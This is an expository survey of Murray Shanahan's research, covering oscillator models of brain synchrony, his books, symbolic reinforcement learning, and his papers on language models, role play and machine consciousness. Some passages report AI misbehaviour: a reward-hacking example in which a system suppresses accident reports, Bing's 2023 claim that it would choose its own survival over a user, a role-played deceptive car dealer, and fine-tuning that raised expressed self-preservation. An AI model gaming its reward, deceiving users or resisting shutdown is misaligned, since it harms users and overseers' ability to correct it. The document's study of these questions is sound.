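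Most mathematical models of synchrony settled into one pattern and stayed there, but prolonged synchrony in the brain is a symptom of a seizure. Shanahan wanted a model with metastability, in which synchronised groups keep forming and dissolving. He described one in *Metastable Chimera States in Community-Structured Oscillator Networks* (Shanahan 2009), which the journal *Chaos* published in 2010. In a chimera state, some oscillators synchronise while other, identical ones do not.

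The model has 256 oscillators in eight communities of 32. Each oscillator connects to the other 31 in its community and to 32 chosen at random from the rest, so it has N = 63 connections. Its phase θ, meaning its position in its cycle, changes according to:

dθᵢ/dt = ω + (1/(N + 1)) Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ − α)

The natural frequency ω is 1 for every oscillator. The coupling strength K is 0.6 within a community, 0.4 between connected oscillators in different communities, and 0 where there is no connection. The phase lag α is the important setting because it determines how strongly connected oscillators attract each other. With no lag, each oscillator moves towards the phases of those it connects to. As the lag approaches a quarter of a cycle, or π/2, this attraction disappears. Shanahan reports his results in terms of β = π/2 − α, the distance from that point. For oscillators nearly in step, the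 attraction is proportional to sin β, so at β = 0.1 it is about a tenth of its full strength.

To measure synchrony, imagine each oscillator in a community as an arrow of length 1 pointing in the direction of its phase. The synchrony φ is the length of the average arrow:

φ_c(t) = | average of e^(iθₖ(t)) over the oscillators k in community c |

If all the arrows point the same way, φ is 1. Two arrows at right angles give 0.71, and two opposite arrows give 0. Metastability, λ, is the variance of φ over time, averaged over the eight communities:

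λ = average over c of [ (1/(T − 1)) Σₜ (φ_c(t) − mean φ_c)² ]

Here T is the number of samples. A community scores zero if it is always synchronised or never synchronised. One that spends equal time at every level of synchrony scores 1/12, or about 0.083, which Shanahan takes as the practical maximum. A second index, χ, is the variance in synchrony across communities at each moment, averaged over time, so it is high when some communities are synchronised and others are not.

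Shanahan ran 500 trials with β chosen at random between 0 and π/4. At β = 0 the oscillators hardly synchronised and both indices were close to zero. Above π/8, or about 0.39, all the communities tended towards full synchrony and the indices were low again. Both indices peaked when β was between 0.05 and 0.15, on the border between disorder and order. In one run with β near 0.1, three communities were highly synchronised from time 250 to 270 and three were not. By time 310 a different combination had synchronised. These combinations varied most at a slightly higher β, around 0.15.

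It isn't obvious why the oscillators keep changing partners, since they are identical and the model contains no random noise. Shanahan said he did not know. The effect does not depend on the exact design, though. In *Metastability and chimera states in modular delay and pulse-coupled oscillator networks* (2012), Wildie and Shanahan found a similar critical region in networks with time-delayed connections.

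### From the model to brain scans

Neuroscientists adopted both the model and its measure of metastability. They use each oscillator to represent a brain region and connect the oscillators according to measurements of the brain's wiring. They compare the simulated activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Shanahan worked on this with colleagues at Imperial, using methods pioneered by Joana Cabral in Barcelona. He reports that the model predicts fMRI data well in various conditions, but only when tuned to the metastable region. This is good evidence that metastability captures something about large-scale brain activity, even though fMRI is too slow to follow the fast rhythms in Fries's hypothesis.

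In 2022 Shanahan, his former doctoral student Pedro Mediano and colleagues at the University of Sussex connected the model to a rival theory, Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory. It holds that consciousness depends on how much of a system's information belongs to the whole rather than to its separate parts, a quantity written as Φ. The researchers calculated a proxy for Φ in the oscillator model and found that it peaked in the same critical region as metastability. The two theories therefore favour the same kind of activity in this model. Observing such activity in a brain would not show which theory was right.

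Shanahan had also wanted a theory that was not limited to the human brain. As a visitor to Nicky Clayton's animal cognition laboratory in Cambridge, he had learned how clever some birds are, although their brains are organised very differently from those of mammals. He predicted that a bird's brain would still have a connective core, a set of hub regions that collect information from across the brain and send it back out. Through Clayton he met Onur Güntürkün, an expert on bird brains, and with three other neuroanatomists they combined scattered studies into a connectome, or wiring map, of the pigeon forebrain. Their 2013 analysis found such a core, which included the hippocampal formation, also a hub in humans, and the bird's counterpart to the human prefrontal cortex.

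The pigeon result confirmed a prediction and suggests that very different brains can share a large-scale organization. It bears less directly on consciousness, because hubs are useful in any network that has to move things efficiently, such as an airline's, and a pigeon could have this wiring whether or not it is conscious. Similarly, Shanahan calls metastability the dynamical signature of consciousness on his version of the theory, but 256 simulated oscillators also produce it, and nobody thinks they are conscious. These patterns may be necessary for consciousness, but they are not sufficient on their own.

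### *Embodiment and the Inner Life*

*Embodiment and the Inner Life* (Shanahan, 2010) brought these ideas together in one theory. Shanahan had already combined the philosophical part with global workspace theory in a 2005 article, "Global access, embodiment, and the conscious subject". He credits the phrase "the space of possible minds" in the book's subtitle to the philosopher Aaron Sloman.

The book begins with the philosophical objection that science seems unable to study a person's inner life, because inner life is private and the physical world is public. Shanahan follows Ludwig Wittgenstein in trying to dissolve this problem. He examines how people use words such as "consciousness", and argues that the supposed divide between inner and outer comes from confusion about language.

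Shanahan then argues that cognition evolved because it improves the loop in which an animal senses, acts, changes its surroundings and senses again. It does this by revealing possible actions that are not immediately obvious. In his account, consciousness helps most in new situations. Habits can run on local brain activity, but a new problem may call for a combination of skills that the animal has never tried. Broadcast through the connective core lets processes with no established link form a coalition. An inner loop like the 2006 robot's then lets the animal try out actions in imagination. Shanahan also uses broadcast and the inner loop to explain inner speech and memory for past events.

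Shanahan calls the book highly speculative and points out that a reader can accept the science and reject the philosophy, or the reverse. The scientific part describes what a brain needs in order to respond flexibly, and researchers can test much of it. It does not address the gap that some philosophers believe exists between brain activity and experience, because the book's case against that gap rests on its Wittgensteinian opening. Shanahan later felt he had more to say about beings so strange that nobody could tell whether they were conscious, and he returned to them in his 2016 essay "Conscious Exotica".

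### *Ex Machina*

Alex Garland has acknowledged the book as a major influence on *Ex Machina* (2014), which he wrote and directed. Shanahan became a scientific advisor on the film, in which the head of a technology company invites a young programmer to his house to judge whether a robot called Ava is conscious.

Garland credited Shanahan with correcting a mistake about the Turing test in early versions of the script, according to a March 2020 *Wired* article. In Alan Turing's test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine, both hidden, and tries to tell which is which. In the film, the programmer can see that Ava is a machine, and her maker tells him that the real question is whether he will still feel that she is conscious. Shanahan later named this the Garland Test. It is about consciousness, whereas Turing proposed his test as a substitute for asking whether machines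 can think.

### *The Technological Singularity*

Shanahan's next book, *The Technological Singularity* (2015), is a short introduction for general readers. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI progress transforms human life beyond recognition, perhaps because machines design ever better machines. Shanahan examines two main ways of reaching human-level AI and then superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability.

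One route is whole brain emulation, in which scientists would map the neurons and connections of a particular brain, simulate their activity on a computer, and then connect the simulation to a real or virtual body. They would emulate a mouse before a human. This route needs enormous advances in scanning and computing, but not an understanding of how intelligence works. Once a human emulation existed, faster hardware could speed it up. At ten times normal speed, an emulated engineer would do a year's work in about five weeks, and the operators could run many copies at once.

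The other way is to engineer AI from scratch. Such a system might learn a model of the world from data and then search for the actions that best achieve its goal, which its designers would express as a reward function. People could make reasonable guesses about how an emulation would behave, because it would start with human motives and ways of thinking. An engineered system need not resemble a human, so its behaviour would be harder to predict, and a powerful one may find ways of earning reward that its designers never considered. If the reward depends on the number of accidents reported in a factory, for instance, the system could earn it by preventing the reports instead of the accidents. The designers have to anticipate such solutions, which becomes harder as the system gets better at finding them.

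Reviewers welcomed the book's balance. *Library Journal* called it an "evenhanded primer". In the *Los Angeles Review of Books* in February 2016, the physicist Sidney Perkowitz noted Shanahan's view that nobody knows whether superintelligent machines would be friendly or hostile, predictable or inscrutable. That caution suits an introduction, but it offers little help to readers who want to know which outcome is most likely.

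Shanahan's public remarks on AI risk were similarly measured. In December 2014 he took a middle position on BBC News in response to warnings from Stephen Hawking. In 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released, he told *The Irish Times* that there was no need to panic yet about machines taking over. He thought that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the breadth of human intelligence, still required several conceptual breakthroughs and that nobody could know when it would arrive. He expected it to bring real understanding and, with that, safer self-driving cars and better medical diagnosis.

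## Machine learning and language models, 2016 to 2026

By 2016, deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, had produced programs that could play Atari video games and Go. These programs needed enormous amounts of practice, often failed when a task changed slightly, and produced no explanations that people could follow. People could follow the reasoning of logic-based AI, but programmers had to write its symbols by hand, and nothing connected those symbols to raw data from a camera or a screen.

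In 2016, the year before he joined DeepMind, Shanahan worked at Imperial on combining deep learning with symbolic AI, alongside his doctoral student Marta Garnelo and Kai Arulkumaran. *Towards Deep Symbolic Reinforcement Learning*, which the three published that year, describes a system in which a neural network turns images into symbols and a second component uses those symbols to learn which actions earn reward.

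### Learning a game from symbols

In the test game, the player is a plus sign that moves up, down, left or right among crosses and circles. Touching a cross earns a point, touching a circle loses one, and the object then disappears. Some versions lay the objects out in the same grid every time, while others scatter them at random. The system has three stages:

1. A small network learns to compress and reconstruct 5,000 images of scattered shapes. Its internal activity is strongest where there is an object and differs from shape to shape, so the program can list the type and position of every object on the screen.
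2. The program tracks objects from one frame to the next. It scores each possible match on distance, on how often one type of object turns into the other, and on whether the number of neighbours is similar. The distance score is 1/(1 + d), so an object that has stayed put scores 1 and one three units away scores 0.25. The program then records where nearby objects are relative to each other, such as a cross two squares above the player.
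3. For each pair of object types, the program learns a table of values Q(s, a), which estimate the reward for taking action a in situation s.

After every move, the program updates the relevant value:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available next. The learning rate α sets how far one experience shifts the estimate, and γ discounts later rewards. Suppose α is 0.5, γ is 0.9 and every value starts at 0. The first time the player moves up onto a cross, the value of that move rises to 0.5, and the second time it rises to 0.75. If the player then moves up from one square further away, the value of that earlier move rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.75, or about 0.34, even though it earns no reward itself.

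The program adds up each move's values for all the nearby objects and chooses the move with the highest total. The tables refer to crosses in general, so what the program learns from one cross applies to all of them.

Garnelo and colleagues compared the system with a deep Q-network (DQN), a type of program that learns directly from pixels and that DeepMind had used for Atari games. The table shows the percentage of crosses among the objects each program collected. Collecting objects at random would give about 50%.

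| Training layout | Test layout | Symbolic system | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Grid | About 70% | 100% |
| Random | Random | About 70% | About 50% |
| Grid | Random | About 70% | About 50% |

In the grid, DQN found a diagonal route that collected only crosses, but this route didn't help once the objects moved. The symbolic system learned the random version in only about 200 training rounds of 100 moves each. It did worse in the grid because it considered only nearby objects and could choose a plan that was good locally but not overall.

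The game suited the method because it had three plain shapes on a uniform background and nothing moved except the player. The researchers also set several thresholds and weights by hand. DQN had only about 100,000 moves of practice, whereas DeepMind had trained it on tens of millions of frames for each Atari game. The experiment therefore shows that symbols can make learning much faster, but not that DQN could never learn the random version.

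At DeepMind, Shanahan continued to work on concepts and common sense. With Irina Higgins, Alexander Lerchner and others, he co-wrote a 2018 paper on SCAN, a network that learned visual concepts and combined them into new ones. In 2020, he and Benjamin Beyret, Matthew Crosby and Lucy Cheke proposed using research on animal cognition to give AI agents common sense about objects and space. *Abstraction for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which he wrote with Mitchell, discusses how agents could learn more abstract concepts.

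### GPT-3 and the question of belief

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, drew Shanahan to language models, he recalls in *Large Language Models*, an overview of his work. GPT-3 could pick up a pattern from a few examples in its prompt. If the prompt follows "brink, brank" with "brunk" and "spliffy, splaffy" with "spluffy", for instance, a capable model will follow "crick, crack" with "cruck". Shanahan says he would not have expected this ability to come from training a network to predict the next word.

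Some of his first work on these models returned to logical reasoning. Shanahan and his colleagues, led by Toni Creswell, found that a popular technique, prompting a model with worked examples that spell out each step, often performed poorly on problems with several steps. They instead had the model first select a few relevant statements, such as "all squirgles are splonky" and "Gilfred is a squirgle", and then, as a separate task, draw one conclusion from those statements alone. The conclusion is added to the available statements and the cycle repeats. The reasoning therefore follows the logical structure of the problem, and a person can check every step.

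In December 2022, soon after the release of ChatGPT, Shanahan examined the words people use about such systems in *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022). The paper distinguishes a chatbot from the LLM inside it, which only predicts the next token. Prompting the LLM with "The first person to walk on the Moon was" amounts to asking which words are likely to come next in human text. The same is true of prompting it with a sentence about Frodo Baggins returning to the Shire, even though the first answer is a fact about the world and the second a fact about a novel.

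Suppose Alice asks her friend Bob and a chatbot which country lies south of Rwanda, and both answer Burundi. Bob can look at a map or ask somebody else, and he can change his mind if he is wrong. A basic chatbot can do none of this, so Shanahan concludes that it does not "really" know the answer. He accepts that an LLM contains knowledge as an encyclopedia does. He also does not object to saying that a chatbot "thinks" something, provided everyone understands this as shorthand.

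Some readers thought Shanahan was dismissing LLMs as mere next-token predictors. He rejects that reading in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), though he admits that some of his sentences invited it. He was discussing when the word "belief" is appropriate. A person asked whether a pot is full of water can walk over and look, but a text-only chatbot cannot. A system that takes images, searches the web or runs code comes closer to what people do, and a robot comes closer still, so talk of belief needs fewer caveats at each step. By this standard, his 2022 conclusion applies much less to today's chatbots, which commonly search the web and run code.

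### Role play

In his 2022 paper, Shanahan warned against careless language but offered little to replace it. He then developed an alternative with Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, drawing on "Simulators", a long blog post by a writer known as Janus. Their paper *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, published in *Nature* in 2023, proposes treating a dialogue agent as a model that produces the words of a character.

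They start with a base model, which has learned only to predict text. To turn it into a dialogue agent, a developer places hidden text before the conversation. This text describes a helpful and knowledgeable AI assistant and gives a few lines of sample dialogue, like the opening of a play. A program then alternates between adding the user's words and having the model generate the assistant's next line. The model continues the text in a way its training data makes likely, so it produces what that character would probably say.

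An actor usually knows the part before going on stage, but many different characters could have spoken the opening lines of a conversation, and the model does not settle on one of them. Shanahan and colleagues describe it as maintaining a distribution over possible characters, which narrows as the conversation goes on. They give no formula for this, but it resembles the standard rule for updating probabilities:

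P(character | conversation) ∝ P(character) × P(conversation | character)

Suppose a conversation so far fits a calm assistant with probability 0.95 and a frightened AI with probability 0.05. The agent then pleads not to be switched off, which the calm assistant would do 1% of the time and the frightened AI 40% of the time. The two weights become 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095 and 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02, so the probability of the frightened AI rises from 5% to about 68%, which can change the rest of the conversation.

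The game of twenty questions makes the idea easier to test. A user asks the agent to think of an object and then tries to guess it. After several answers, the object has to be metal, lifeless and small enough for a pocket. The user gives up, and the agent names a key. If the user has it generate that last reply again, it may name a coin, which fits the earlier answers equally well. A person who had chosen a key at the start would not do this. The agent never chose anything and only kept its answers consistent. (An agent that can write itself a hidden note could record a choice and keep to it, as Shanahan and colleagues point out.)

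The same approach separates three kinds of false statement:

- **Making things up.** The agent has no settled answer, so its replies vary widely when the user regenerates them.
- **An honest mistake by the character.** A model trained before the 2022 football World Cup may name France, the 2018 winners, as champions. Regenerated replies mostly agree, because a knowledgeable person in 2018 would have said the same.
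- **Deception by the character.** Suppose a prompt casts the agent as a crooked car dealer. One buyer knows a car's mileage but not its age, and another knows its age but not its mileage. The dealer has to lie to each about something different, so a tester who plays both buyers can catch the contradiction.

Role play also explains apparent self-awareness. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a user that it would probably choose its own survival over his. The training text is full of people who fear death and fictional AIs that fight for survival, so a model can easily continue a conversation in that style. On this account there is no true self behind the characters, only role play "all the way down". Shanahan and colleagues did not find this very reassuring, because an agent with access to email or a bank account can do real damage while playing a threatened AI.

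Their account fits base models best. This is a serious weakness, because companies train nearly all public chatbots further on people's judgements of their replies. This fine-tuning favours one consistent character, which may become more like the system's own disposition than a part it plays. Shanahan had earlier argued that fine-tuning only slightly skews the model's predictions, but in May 2023 he and his co-authors conceded that its effect was unclear and that the distinction between the model and its characters might start to break down.

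They replied by citing an experiment by Ethan Perez and colleagues, in which some fine-tuning made models more likely to express a desire for self-preservation, and argued that taking such statements literally is no safer after fine-tuning than before. Their argument is a good reason to distrust what a chatbot outputs about itself, but it does not show that a fine-tuned model lacks stable dispositions of its own.

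Shanahan later softened his position on goals. If an agent plans a purchase and then makes it, the purchase is real, and in such cases he sees little difference between playing an assistant with a goal and having that goal. Researchers still cite the original paper, including in *ANIMASK* (2026), on role play in simulated story worlds, and *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026).

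### Conscious exotica

Shanahan avoided writing about consciousness for several years after joining DeepMind, but because of language models he returned to the subject of his 2016 essay "Conscious Exotica". He uses the term for possible beings that are conscious but very unlike humans. If such a being could be so strange that nobody could ever find out whether it was conscious, consciousness would seem to be a private, hidden fact, contrary to his Wittgensteinian argument in *Embodiment and the Inner Life*.

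In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, Shanahan (2024) again draws on Wittgenstein's argument that words for sensations have a meaning only because other people can judge whether someone is using them correctly. He therefore asks how people would come to call a strange being "conscious", and what contact with it they would need first. He answers that they would have to "engineer an encounter", which means putting themselves in a position to interact with the being in a shared world and to see purpose in what it does.

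For an octopus, this requires only diving equipment. Divers have spent years among octopuses, scientists have studied their behaviour and nervous systems, and attitudes towards them have changed without anyone having direct access to an octopus's mind. A 2021 report found with high confidence that octopuses met seven of its eight criteria for sentience, and British law recognised them as sentient the following year.

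Shanahan's harder case is a featureless white cube that astronauts find on the Moon. Scientists discover that the patterns of heat inside it are a computation that simulates a world with an agent moving about in it. Engineers then work out how to put an object into that world and control it, so that people can interact with the agent much as a diver can with an octopus. They still don't know whether to call the agent conscious, but interacting with it gives them a way to start deciding. If its behaviour stayed unintelligible whatever anyone tried, the word "conscious" would have no use there. Shanahan calls the region of possible minds like this the "void of inscrutability".

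Text-only chatbots fail Shanahan's test because they have no body and nobody can be with them in a shared world. Adding image input or web search does not change this. The test does not exclude paralysed patients who cannot communicate, because an encounter with them is still possible in principle if they were cured. A robot or a character in a virtual world could pass if it dealt with objects in a clearly purposeful way, but passing would only make it a candidate for consciousness.

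Shanahan argues that any difference between acting conscious and being conscious must show up in behaviour or in the mechanism behind it. This is his reply to the objection that a robot built on a language model could act the part perfectly and still feel nothing. People who hear a scream, for example, stop worrying when they learn that it was a recording. If investigation instead showed that the robot's mechanisms did the same job as those in a brain, he thinks there would be no difference left between acting and the real thing.

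In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth rejects the approach itself. He holds that whether something is conscious is a matter of fact, which social or linguistic agreement does not determine. The octopus is a good example for his side, since it is natural to think that octopuses either had feelings before 2022 or did not, whatever Parliament decided. Shanahan can reply that people ordinarily treat truth as more than agreement, so they may go on saying that science discovered octopus sentience. This explains how people talk, but it will not satisfy anyone who wants to know what the octopuses felt. Shanahan thinks that this remaining question is confused. The dispute therefore depends on whether Wittgenstein was right about private experience, and further research on octopuses or chatbots is unlikely to settle it.

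### Time and self in a chatbot

In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, Shanahan (2025) asks what time and selfhood could be like for a chatbot if people began calling it conscious. He limits the question to text-only systems of early 2024 that kept no memory between conversations. A computer running such a system can pause for a second or a year between two tokens without affecting the output, whereas a child catching a ball cannot pause halfway. An animal's surroundings also change little from one moment to the next, while each token is unlike the one before. Shanahan compares human experience to a string of similar pearls, and a chatbot's would be more like a string of beads in randomly assorted colours.

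It is also unclear what a chatbot's "I" refers to. In "I am still learning", it must refer to something larger than the current conversation, because the model does not change during the conversation. If a user complains about a remark in another window and the chatbot denies having made it, "I" can only mean the current conversation. A self confined to one conversation would be active only during replies, and a user could copy it, edit its past, or continue it with a different model.

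Shanahan finds that no candidate holds up as the real self. He compares this with the teaching of Nāgārjuna, a Buddhist philosopher of the second to third century, that nothing, including the self, exists independently. He concludes that there is no ultimately right answer to whether such a system is conscious, and that people can only look for ways of speaking that ring true, as a good metaphor does.

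This is more permissive than his position a year earlier, when he wrote that applying the language of consciousness to something without a body strayed impossibly far from its original use. He now gives weight to the fact that people have always talked about ghosts, angels and gods. But the new standard is vaguer, because people can disagree much more easily about what rings true than about whether they share a world with something.

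Some of these ideas came from Shanahan's long conversations with chatbots, including a 43,000-word one with Anthropic's Claude in March 2024. He does not treat the chatbots' output as testimony. In *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models*, Shanahan and Singler (2024) find little argument or evidence for taking seriously a model's claims to be conscious. *The Xeno Sutra* (2025), which Shanahan co-wrote, nevertheless interprets a "sacred" text that a chatbot generated in one of his conversations, and suggests that such a text gains meaning from the depth of the commentary it prompts.

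### The 2026 keynote and Alexander Lerchner

On 22 May 2026 Shanahan gave the closing keynote at a conference on AI and philosophy at University College London. ChainCatcher's *Full Text of Google Chief Scientist Shanahan's Speech* (2026) is a rough machine-translated transcript that gets his job title wrong. Its wording is therefore unreliable, but the main examples are clear.

He first discussed understanding. After a chatbot reformatted his bibliography and then corrected a detail when he asked, he found it hard not to say that it had understood him. He said that asking whether it "really" understood can be useful if it leads people to look at the mechanism. Researchers at Anthropic examined how a model added 36 and 59, and found that one part estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out only the last digit, which together gave 95. Shanahan was willing to call this a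 peculiar kind of understanding.

He was more cautious about belief. People say that a satnav "thinks" the car is still in the car park, although it has no idea what a car park is. A chatbot can discuss somebody's boiler at length, which makes it much more tempting to say that it believes things, but he still held back from saying this of a system that only exchanges text. According to ChainCatcher's summary, lasting memory and long-running tasks may give future agents a more stable identity.

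Two months earlier, Alexander Lerchner, Shanahan's DeepMind colleague and SCAN co-author, had taken a far more definite view in *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), arguing that no program can be conscious, however sophisticated. He rejects computational functionalism, the theory that consciousness depends only on a system's abstract pattern of causes and effects, not on what the system is made of.

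Lerchner starts from the claim that computation is a description of a physical process, not part of the process itself. The voltage in a chip, for example, varies continuously, and it represents digits only because engineers decided to count high voltages as ones and low voltages as zeros. Lerchner calls whoever makes such a division a mapmaker, and holds that a mapmaker must already have experiences. Computation would then depend on experience and could not produce it. On this view, a computer could simulate the behaviour of a conscious being without being one. Lerchner does not limit consciousness to living things, but says that if a machine were ever conscious, it would be because of its physical makeup, not its program.

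A critique on the forum LessWrong, *Computation Enables Action*, calls the claim of impossibility absurd and says there is nothing magical about biological brains. This does not refute Lerchner, who agrees that consciousness need not be biological. A better objection is that a chip's circuits respond differently to high and low voltages whether or not anybody interprets them. Lerchner can answer that the voltages alone then cause the chip's behavior, and their meanings play no part. But the same seems to be true of nerve impulses, and brains are conscious.

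Shanahan does not defend computational functionalism either, because he thinks it also mistakenly treats mind and matter as two things whose relationship needs explaining. Neither he nor Lerchner gives any weight to a chatbot's claims to be conscious. Shanahan thinks that putting a language model in a robot could make the robot a candidate for consciousness, though people would have to live with it for some time before they knew what to call it. Lerchner disagrees. He thinks a body would do nothing to make the program conscious, and that reaching this conclusion does not require a complete theory of consciousness.
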